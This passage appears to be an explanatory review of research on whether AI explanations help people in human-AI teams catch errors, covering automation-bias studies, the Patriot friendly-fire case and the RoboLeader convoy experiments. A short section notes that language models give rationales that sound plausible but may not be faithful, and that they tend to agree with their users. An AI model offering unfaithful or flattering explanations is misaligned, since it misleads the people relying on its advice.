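# Explanations in Human-AI Teams: When They Help People Catch Errors and When They Backfire

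## What explanations are meant to do when people work with AI

Many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. Suppose someone considering a used car asks a program whether the price is fair. The program analyzes photographs and technical data and rates the car as overpriced. The buyer can accept or overrule this. The program is usually right, but the buyer can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right this time.

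An explanation is information that comes with an AI's output about why the system produced it. The car program might add that high mileage counted most against the car. A buyer who knows that the car got a new engine last year, a fact missing from the data, then has a reason to overrule the program, while a buyer who knows of no such fact has a reason to accept its advice. Explanations in human-AI teams are meant to show users why the system errs when it errs, and so help them tell good advice from bad. The pair might then do better than either the person or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. There are other reasons to explain a decision, such as legal duties to the people it affects, but these apply whether or not the explanation improves anyone's decisions.

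In a well-known early demonstration from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers first showed people ten of its labels, two of them wrong, without explanations. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations that marked the parts of each picture behind the label. The sample was small, and the fault was easy for anyone to recognise once they saw it, since snow is not part of a wolf. The participants were also judging the classifier as a whole, which is easier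 than deciding whether to accept its label for one animal.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is an attitude. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Lee and See's definition, in which trusting an agent means expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's advice. People often rely on systems they trust, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that they may also have to rely on a system they distrust. This review of 22 experiments distinguishes trust and reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. A questionnaire about trust cannot show whether people do this.

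People can rely on an AI too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Experimenters can measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that users accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes overreliance as the more frequent outcome in experiments.

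Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a brief on military human-machine teams from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warn that too little trust leaves a capable system unused and too much leads people to follow a limited one. Calibration does not guarantee good decisions, and the National Academies cite research in which it failed to improve performance. One reason is that knowing when to doubt the machine helps little if the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, because the person then has no better answer.

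Three more terms describe how people rely too heavily on a system or a first impression. Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking a system less because one assumes it is working well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Anchoring is giving the first information received too much weight in later judgments. For example, a buyer who hears a price of 9,000 euros and then finds rust may anchor on that price and take off less than the rust warrants.

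*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, distinguishes two errors that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, people fail to notice a problem because the machine did not alert them. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka's team had 80 students fly simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

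These students guessed that the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. By that measure they trusted it too little, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. This is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

### A false fire alert and a friendly aircraft

Professional pilots did no better with a false engine-fire alert than students did with a wrong alert about a gauge. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of airliners with electronic displays through simulated flights. As Konaev and colleagues recount the study, an automated alert warned of an engine fire although the other engine readings were normal and no other indicator showed trouble. All 25 pilots shut the engine down. They also missed 55% of the other automation failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude, and the more experienced pilots were less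 likely to notice failures. Caution may partly explain the shutdowns, since ignoring a real fire may be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine, but it does not explain the missed altitude errors.

The other standard example is the accidental shooting down of a US Navy aircraft by Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and assessed the shootings for the Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference with the radar caused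 the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order was enough to cause a launch. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The official account differs in places. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described a US Central Command summary in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Each report seemed to confirm the others, and the operators became "increasingly confident". In both accounts, people acted on a false classification. Konaev and colleagues cite investigations that partly blamed "unwarranted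 and uncritical trust in automation". They add that the operators were young, had been given too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and were expecting chemical attacks.

The two cases show the problem and give a reason to try explanations as a remedy, but neither tested explanations. The flight study examined how pilots respond to an alert, and the Patriot shooting offers no comparison between crews with and without explanations. Konaev and colleagues mention evidence that operators are more likely to accept a machine's solution without question when they find it harder to separate the factors behind it. They therefore regard transparency as essential for calibrating trust. Transparency is the extent to which users can see what a system is doing, why, and how well it is likely to perform.

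The brief says such technical features are necessary but not sufficient, and recommends research on the people as well as the machines. It cites, for example, simulations in which a robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot best when its display showed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome, and adding information about uncertainty did not raise their trust further. The brief also warns that operators may not perform best with the most detailed display, even if it is transparent.

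### Kinds of explanation, faithful and plausible

Explanations come in several forms. Some highlight the inputs that mattered, such as words in a text or regions of an image. LIME, the method in the husky experiment, does this by blanking out parts of a picture in many combinations, recording how the classifier's output changes, and fitting a simple model to the changes. It then highlights the parts with the largest weights in that model. Others show similar earlier cases with known answers, so that users can judge whether the resemblance is real. Still others give a written rationale, which a language model now usually generates.

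A confidence figure, such as "85% sure", is a borderline case of an explanation because it indicates how likely the answer is to be right but not why. It still informs the same decision about whether to rely on the answer, and researchers often test it alongside other explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that written and visual explanations had only a slight, statistically nonsignificant effect on users' reliance, while showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and hold back when it was wrong.

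An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to the person reading it. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which matters most when the advice is wrong. A faithful explanation of the classifier's mistake about a husky would point to the snow, and the user would see the mistake. An explanation that pointed to the shape of the ears would be plausible but would hide the mistake.

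Highlighted image regions depend on choices in the explanation method, though they may look like direct evidence of what a system used. *LIMEtree* (2020) re-examined the snow explanation for a picture of a husky. LIME had filled each blanked-out region with that region's average colour. For snow, this is an off-white that still resembles snow, so the blanking removed very little. Filling the regions with solid black instead changed the explanation. This casts doubt on the importance of the snow in that picture, but not on the fault that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built into their own classifier.

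There is even more reason to doubt written rationales. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model generates its rationale through the same text-producing process as its answer, with no access to how the answer arose. Asking for a rationale may also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users, which makes their rationales more welcome without making them more accurate. How plausible a rationale seems also depends on the reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

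The usual test for faithfulness is to remove the words an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider this unreliable for language models, which may still classify a text as positive or negative after all the sentiment words are removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because tests rely on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

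Such rationales do carry information about what drives a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used language models to predict how another model would answer, with and without that model's own explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. But about two thirds of those predictions stayed wrong, and a user reading a single rationale cannot tell how much of it to believe.

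### Counting what an explanation gains and loses

To tell whether explanations improve decisions, we need to count both the right advice users accept and the wrong advice they reject. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, and the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, users accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

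| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice overruled (of 20) | Team's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| With explanations | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Explanations reduce underreliance from 15% to 10% but raise overreliance from 50% to 70%, leaving accuracy unchanged. A researcher who looked only at accuracy, in the last column, would conclude that the explanations had no effect. People follow the AI in 86 cases instead of 78, which could be mistaken for success if it were the only measure. In both conditions, the team does slightly worse than the AI would have done alone.

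The overall rate of reliance is an especially poor guide to how well a team performs, because the same rate can produce very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow its advice two thirds of the time. The team is right every time if people reject only wrong advice, but just a third of the time if they reject only right advice.

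The team's accuracy is the AI's accuracy times the share of right advice accepted, plus the AI's error rate times the share of wrong advice overruled. Subtracting the figure without explanations from the figure with them gives a formula for what the explanations contributed:

net effect = p × gain when the AI is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong

Here p is the AI's accuracy, the gain is the rise in the share of right advice accepted, and the loss is the rise in the share of wrong advice accepted. Either can be negative. An explanation that helps people catch errors makes the loss negative, so the second term adds to accuracy. In the example, the net effect is 0.8 × 5 points − 0.2 × 20 points, which is zero.

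The students in Skitka's study fit the same pattern, though they had an automated aid rather than explanations. Based on the differences between the published averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Overall, they gave about 5 more correct responses, despite their errors of omission and commission.

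The net effect therefore depends heavily on p, the share of cases in which the AI is right. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the loss when it is wrong has to be four times the gain when it is right to cancel that gain. At 95% the loss has to be nineteen times as large, and at 50% an equal loss is enough. An explanation that merely makes people more willing to accept any advice will tend to raise accuracy when the AI is very good, without making anyone better at catching errors. The same explanation may lower accuracy in a laboratory where the experimenters have made half of the advice wrong.

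Recent experiments have produced results similar to the example. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants also read a written rationale in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The rationales led people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and accuracy did not measurably change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly found that users became more confident after reading explanations, but no more accurate than they were with the AI's answer alone.

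Explanations can also improve decisions overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more willing to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct, and their decisions became more accurate because the AI was usually right. If, say, acceptance of right and of wrong advice both rose by 4 points, the formula would give a net gain of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points. There is no sign that people had learned to recognise the AI's mistakes.

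The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers and that all errors are equally bad. With more than two answers, a user may rightly reject the AI's advice and then choose another wrong answer, so the second term should count only cases where overruling the AI led to the right answer. A missile crew that fires on a friendly aircraft and a crew that fails to fire on a real missile have each made one error, but anyone who thinks one error is worse has to multiply each term by the severity of the error involved before comparing the terms.

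## Telling users why a soldier-detection aid makes mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested an explanation on a military task much simpler than operating Patriot. Students at Cameron University used an automated aid to judge whether slides of Fort Sill terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. This explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

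*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the task used in related experiments. Each student saw about 200 slides, for about three quarters of a second each. Roughly half contained a soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. The experimenters told students that the aid, a "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. It then displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students were to treat missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there as equally serious. The two mistakes would seldom be equally serious in combat, but this instruction makes a simple count of mistakes a fair score here.

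### How a good aid lost its users' trust

Before the slides began, the experimenters asked some students how many mistakes they expected the contrast detector to make in 200 slides. They guessed about 14 on average, or 93% accuracy. Other students, who were going to see an earlier participant's answers instead, expected about 46. The instructions had warned both groups that their aid was imperfect. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 200 slides, and one that is right 75% of the time makes 50, so even a useful detector was likely to make more mistakes than the students expected.

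Users can see at once that the aid's answer of "absent" is wrong when a soldier is in plain view, but they often can't tell whether the aid was right when the soldier is well hidden. Without feedback, they will therefore notice the aid's failures mainly on easy slides, where they needed no help, and may never learn that it succeeded on hard ones.

Later experiments fit this account. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen before. In each of 40 rounds they answered alone, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again and rated their trust in the aid. A mistake by the aid reduced trust more if the final outcome was bad, and marginally more if the person had got the answer right alone. In other target-detection experiments, people whose aid made mistakes on easy cases also disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and performed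 worse as a result.

In a 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how reliable an aid seems with how reliable they think they are, and that they tend to overrate themselves. This could explain why people reject an aid that still makes fewer mistakes than they do, which disappointment alone doesn't explain. In their experiments, students recorded their own answer to each slide before seeing the aid's. They could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

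Distrust was only part of the reason students chose not to rely on the aid. In one of these experiments, 23% of the students wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt morally obliged to rely on their own work, and one thought it "more fair" to earn coupons that way. There was also little money at stake. A student who was right on 80% of slides would have earned an average of 50 cents more by choosing an aid that was right on 90%. People might accept help more readily when a mistake has worse consequences. But Dzindolet and colleagues suspected that underreliance could be the bigger problem in combat, and they mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems.

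### Seeing the aid's answer first

Students relied too much on the same kind of aid when they saw its answer before giving their own. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students judged 226 slides, with or without an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those with an aid had an estimated error rate of 27% when it was wrong and 13% when it was right. The researchers called the first misuse and the second disuse, roughly overreliance and underreliance. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of reliability. Both figures include mistakes that students would have made without an aid.

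Misuse had the higher rate, but it did not necessarily cause most of the mistakes. If both rates held for an aid that was right on 180 of 200 slides, students would make about 23 mistakes on those 180 slides and only about 5 on the other 20. Most of their mistakes would come from departing from good advice, and they would get about 29 slides wrong, compared with 20 for the aid alone. If the aid were right on only 120 slides, students would make about 16 mistakes when it was right and 22 when it was wrong, far fewer in total than the 80 the aid would make alone.

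Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and the coupon experiments to automation bias, since students who had to commit to an answer first could not use the aid as a shortcut. They call this evidence indirect, and the comparison is loose. The coupon experiments measured a single choice at the end, while the other study measured mistakes on each slide. Neither varied only the order of judgment and advice. The results give some reason to have people judge before they see advice, but the students who did so then turned down a better aid.

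### An excuse or a warning

Telling users why an aid makes mistakes can help them in two ways. If they know that stray contrasts sometimes cause errors, they need not conclude from a mistake that the detector is useless. An explanation can also help them recognize cases the detector is likely to get wrong. For example, if users learned that it tends to miss soldiers in deep shade, they could doubt the answer "absent" on shady slides and accept it elsewhere.

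The explanation in the third of the 2003 studies seems to have led students to excuse the aid's mistakes. Among students who received it, those whose aid was worse than they were at the task relied on it as much as those whose aid was better. If they had used the explanation to identify the aid's mistakes, those with the worse aid would have found more of them and relied on it less. The explanation also couldn't help students judge whether their aid was good, because it was a general account of why contrast detectors err and would apply to both aids.

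The explanation would also have been hard to use on individual slides, because each was visible for less than a second. Even students who knew what misled the detector had little time to look for it.

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can still improve decisions if the aid is more accurate than its user, but this explanation also encouraged reliance on less accurate aids. Unlike the explanation, a record of past mistakes distinguishes a good aid from a bad one. In a further experiment in the 2001 report, feedback about the detector's superior performance reduced underreliance, whether users received it after each slide or at the end. Such feedback helps users decide whether to use an aid at all, but not whether to trust its answer on a particular slide.

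### Snow forecasts with and without the raw data

Two recent experiments came closer to separating information that can reveal individual errors from information that can't. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Short (2026) asked students to decide whether a school should close because of snow, which it should if at least six inches fell. Each student received ten forecasts from each of two fictional services. Following either service would lead to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for others. One service gave only the predicted number of inches. The other also showed raw data, consisting of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm and the wind.

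The first experiment, with 208 students, simulated errors that arise because weather is hard to predict. The raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so students could not use the data to spot a mistake. The second experiment, with 163 students, simulated errors in the service's calculations. The raw data agreed with the snow that later fell, so a student who noticed a mismatch with the forecast had a reason to overrule it.

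| Effect of adding raw data | When the data could not reveal errors | When the data could reveal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Rose | Rose |
| Trust in the service at the end | No clear change | Rose, but only at 70% reliability |
| Following the forecast | No clear change | Fell, mainly at 70% reliability |
| Correct decisions | Fell | No clear change |

As in the soldier-detection studies, information that could not help people identify a single mistake still raised their trust in the first experiment, at least from one forecast to the next. But it did not raise their reliance, perhaps because there was less lost reliance to restore. Students followed even the 70% service about 85% of the time. They also reported that they usually trust weather forecasts "quite a bit", and most people have seen enough wrong forecasts not to expect perfection.

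Students who can't tell which forecasts are wrong do best by following all of them, which makes them right 70% of the time. If they followed a random 70% of the forecasts, they would be right only 58% of the time. This counts against Short's view that 85% is too high because people should follow a service about as often as it is right.

The fall in correct decisions in the first experiment suggests that the raw data did harm, but differences in the forecasts may explain it instead. Each service had its own fixed series of forecasts, so the services with and without raw data differed in more than the display. At 90% reliability, both services predicted exactly six inches twice. The service without raw data was wrong once, while the service with raw data was right both times. Students were more likely to overrule forecasts close to the six-inch threshold. Overruling a six-inch forecast could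 therefore produce a correct answer with the first service but only errors with the second, regardless of how students interpreted the icons.

In the second experiment, students overruled the forecast more often when they had the raw data, but they made no more correct decisions. Any additional errors they caught were therefore roughly offset by good forecasts they rejected. If the series with raw data was harder in this experiment too, the data could have helped slightly even though the score did not change. The difference in accuracy between the two experiments fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and reliance did not differ clearly between them.

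The raw data were also poorly suited to catching errors. Short built the displays so that two signs of heavy snow stood for four to six inches and three signs for six to eight, but did not tell the students. Every error that changed the right decision was only two inches, so students had to work out the scale themselves and then spot a difference of about one sign to notice it. Several said the display confused them.

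Even so, 78% of the students in the first experiment and 84% in the second preferred the service with raw data. In both experiments, more than half thought it made more accurate predictions, although the two services were equally reliable.

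## Explaining route changes to a convoy operator

Students in Short's snow experiments could find a forecasting mistake only by working out a scale nobody had explained to them. When RoboLeader, a route-planning agent from the US Army Research Laboratory, gave operators a reason for a detour, they could check the reason more easily by comparing it with their commander's latest message.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants guided a convoy of three simulated vehicles through a town: their own manned vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible dangers, such as a sniper, a roadblock or fog. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the planned route. Each of the three half-hour missions included six suggestions,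 two of them wrong.

The commander's messages confirmed some dangers and reported that others had cleared. If a danger had cleared, the convoy should have stayed on its route, but RoboLeader suggested a detour anyway. Operators therefore had the information they needed to make all 18 decisions correctly, but it was hard to keep track of because they also had to watch camera feeds for threats, answer questions from command and ignore messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

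*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) lists the three kinds of message that RoboLeader showed, of which each participant saw only one. Some participants saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". Others also saw a reason, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog", followed by "Reroute to avoid Dense Fog". The rest saw the same reason with the age of the report in hours, as in "Dense Fog TOR: 1" (TOR means time of report). The researchers added the age to encourage operators to think about the quality of the information.

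In the first experiment, operators learned nothing new from the reason, since the map already showed an icon for the fog. If the reason helped, it probably did so by drawing their attention to the fog when they had to decide.

### A reason helped, but adding the report time did not

The first experiment had 60 participants from a university pool open to students and local people. Their average age was 21, and 20 of them received each kind of message. The map showed dangers only on the planned route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe.

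| First experiment (averages) | No reason | Reason | Reason and report time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Seconds to decide when the suggestion was wrong | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (scale of 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

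Giving operators a reason reduced overreliance from 54% to 19%. Underreliance hardly changed, at 7% without the reason and 9% with it, so the reason helped operators tell wrong suggestions from right ones rather than just making them reject more suggestions. The explanation in the soldier-detection study had not helped people tell the two apart. The reason also did not slow operators down. Those who received it spotted as many threats on the camera feeds as those who did not, and raised fewer false alarms.

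When the report time was added, overreliance rose again to 44%. Both changes in overreliance were statistically significant. The results for total correct decisions are less conclusive, because two thirds of the suggestions were right and operators accepted nearly all of those regardless of the message. The improvement from adding the reason narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and the decline after adding the report time was not significant.

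Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 correct decisions, so all three groups did better on average than RoboLeader would have done alone. Nobody worked without RoboLeader, so we can't tell whether the teams also did better than a person alone.

Operators who saw the reason without the report time made the best use of RoboLeader but gave it the lowest trust scores, significantly lower than those from operators who also saw the report time. A designer who chose the message with the highest trust score would have included the report time, and operators would have accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

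Results within the report-time group also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Six of the twelve participants in the experiment who made all 18 decisions correctly were in this group, so the report time did not confuse everyone. But the group also included most of the people who accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions despite having a reason.

The report's age could hardly have helped anyone find the errors, though. In the messages Wright lists for this experiment, the report was one hour old in 15 of 18 cases and never more than three hours old, which is too little variation to separate the six wrong suggestions from the twelve right ones. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tell participants how to use this information. Some may have found "TOR: 1" reassuring because fog reported an hour ago is probably still there. They may then have given too little weight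 to the commander's message that it had cleared. This would explain the high trust and acceptance without anyone being careless or overwhelmed, but the experiment did not test it.

### When the map showed dangers on both routes

The second experiment had another 60 participants, and the map now showed dangers on the detour as well as on the planned route. The longer messages listed each danger with the weight RoboLeader had given it, marked H, M or L for high, medium or low.

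| Second experiment (averages) | No reasons | Reasons | Reasons and report times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Seconds to decide when the suggestion was wrong | 11.1 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Trust in RoboLeader (scale of 12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

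None of the differences between the three groups was significant. The group with report times again accepted the most wrong suggestions, but this could be chance.

The extra information on the map made operators more willing to reject suggestions, but no better at telling which ones were wrong. Operators who received no reasons accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they also rejected almost three more right suggestions than their counterparts in the first experiment, and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Among operators who received reasons without report times, correct decisions fell from 15.7 to 13.3.

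Wright's explanation is that the map showed one danger on the planned route and two on the detour, so operators had more reason to reject a suggestion than to accept it. Wright therefore warns against treating the two experiments as a fair comparison between less and more information.

The messages may have added to the problem. One gave dense fog high weight, a possible sniper medium weight and a roadblock low weight, and recommended a detour to avoid the fog. The fog was on the planned route, so the sniper and the roadblock were apparently on the detour. An operator who would rather drive through fog than past a sniper had a good reason to refuse the detour. The message showed that RoboLeader ranked the dangers differently, but not why. If the researchers had classed the suggestion as right, they counted the refusal as the operator's mistake.

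The second experiment leaves open whether reasons can help informed operators. Overreliance was already so low that reasons could not reduce it much further. Underreliance was about 31%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the particular reasons given did not lead operators to accept more of the good suggestions.

### Complacent or overloaded

In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) treated every wrong suggestion an operator accepted as a sign of complacent behaviour, and also described the acceptances as automation bias. But the number of acceptances doesn't show why operators accepted the suggestions. They could have been complacent and not checked, or they could have been overloaded, tried to check but been unable to put the information together, and accepted the suggestion for lack of a better answer.

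Several signs can distinguish complacency from overload. Complacent operators should decide quickly, spend little time looking at the relevant messages and have attention to spare for other tasks. Overloaded operators should take longer, look back and forth between sources, report more strain and do worse on their other tasks. Complacency should also cause the most mistakes among operators who are most trusting of automation, and overload among those who can hold less in working memory.

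In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) investigated the cause by examining where on the screen participants looked and what they decided in the low-information setting. They concluded that operators given no reason were probably complacent, while those shown the report time were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

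Overload does not explain other evidence from the first experiment well. The extra information was only a short label and a number. The simulation also paused after participants acknowledged a suggestion, so they could take their time deciding. Those who saw the report time rated their time pressure and frustration lower than those who saw the reason alone, although these differences did not meet the strict threshold the researchers set for comparing several ratings. They also did better on questions about what the convoy had passed.

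*Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that the ambiguous information increased effort. But in the 2017 report, the average effort rating was 76 for operators without a reason, 71 for those given the reason, and 72 for those also given the report time. Pupil size and the number and length of fixations, which researchers use as signs of mental workload, did not differ significantly between the groups.

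People may still have been overloaded. Where they looked while deciding may be better evidence than how they later remembered feeling, and someone who has given up on a difficult problem may feel little pressure. But the case for overload in the first experiment is weaker than the eye-movement study's conclusion suggests.

The signs of overload are somewhat clearer in the second experiment, where the messages were much longer. Operators who received both reasons and report times spotted about 40 threats, compared with 48 for those who received only reasons, a borderline significant difference. People with less working memory also accepted more wrong suggestions. But the results also show signs of complacency, since among operators who received reasons, those whose attitudes to automation made them more prone to complacency caught fewer of RoboLeader's mistakes.

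Decision times do not show whether operators who saw report times were complacent or overloaded, because Wright and colleagues give two different averages for this group. When these operators accepted a wrong suggestion in the second experiment, they took 12.4 seconds according to one table and 15.7 seconds according to another. Operators who saw only reasons took 14.4 seconds. The researchers interpreted the shorter times as a sign of complacency, but if the higher figure is correct, the operators who saw report times were slower, which makes overload more plausible.

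The two explanations call for different remedies. If operators are complacent, they need a reason to check. Training could show them RoboLeader's mistakes, or the system could ask them to make their own choice before it shows its suggestion. Adding another line to a message will not help if they don't read it. Overloaded operators need less information to combine, so a designer could remove the report time, or have the system compare the times and warn operators when the commander's message is more recent than the report behind the suggestion.

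The wrong remedy could make matters worse. Requiring an overloaded operator to record a choice before each suggestion adds to their work, while a complacent operator who gets shorter messages is less likely to notice a mistake. Removing a competing task, such as watching the camera feeds, might help in both cases, since competing tasks encourage complacency as well as overload.

### What an agent should show its operator

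The RoboLeader experiments drew on a broader account of what an agent should show, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it, means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information about the agent, which *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) summarises:

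- what the agent is doing, including its goal, current state and intended action
- why it is doing so, including its reasoning and the limits it has to consider
- what it expects to happen, including the chance of success or failure and any uncertainty in the prediction

A convoy display with all three might recommend the eastern road because of fog on the planned route, and show a predicted ten-minute delay and a one-in-five chance that the eastern road is blocked.

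*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes another framework, which Lyons proposed in 2013. Unlike the three levels above, it includes what a robot shows people about its model of them, such as its estimate of the operator's state. That estimate would help a system decide how much to show a busy operator.

RoboLeader's three kinds of message do not correspond to the model's three levels. The experiments varied only how much of the agent's reasoning operators saw, which belongs to the second level. The report time was not a prediction or a statement of uncertainty, so operators had to work out for themselves what a one-hour-old report implied about the road ahead. The poor results with report times are therefore not evidence against showing predictions or uncertainty.

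More transparency seems to have worked better in other simulations based on the model. Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied operators managing several unmanned vehicles and found that access to an agent's reasoning did not increase response time or overall workload. Wright and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such access helps people calibrate their trust. The first RoboLeader experiment also found no increase in either, but the second did not find the improvements in trust, situation awareness and performance on other tasks that earlier studies had reported.

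The 2025 review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* reports that transparency improved performance and trust in both a multi-vehicle system called IMPACT and simulations of the Autonomous Squad Member, the robotic mule from the Georgetown brief. It adds that operators had more work and took longer to decide under some conditions.

Results may have been better with predictions because operators could see what the information meant for their decision, whereas with a report time they had to work that out themselves. But the studies also differed in their tasks and displays, and none directly compared a prediction with a report time.

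A display can add to operators' workload and still help them. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested a mission-planning system that showed operators the information it had used to plan routes. Involving operators in the observation stage of planning increased their workload but made them less prone to overreliance, and the teams performed better when the AI was unreliable.

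The same study also gave operators more interaction with the AI's proposed solution. When the AI was always right, this increased their workload and reduced their trust in the AI and the awareness of the situation they shared with it. When the AI was unreliable, the added interaction seemed to help them calibrate their trust. Operators gain little from checking an AI that makes no mistakes, but checking can be worth the effort if the AI is wrong a third of the time, as RoboLeader was.

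## How early experience with a system anchors its users

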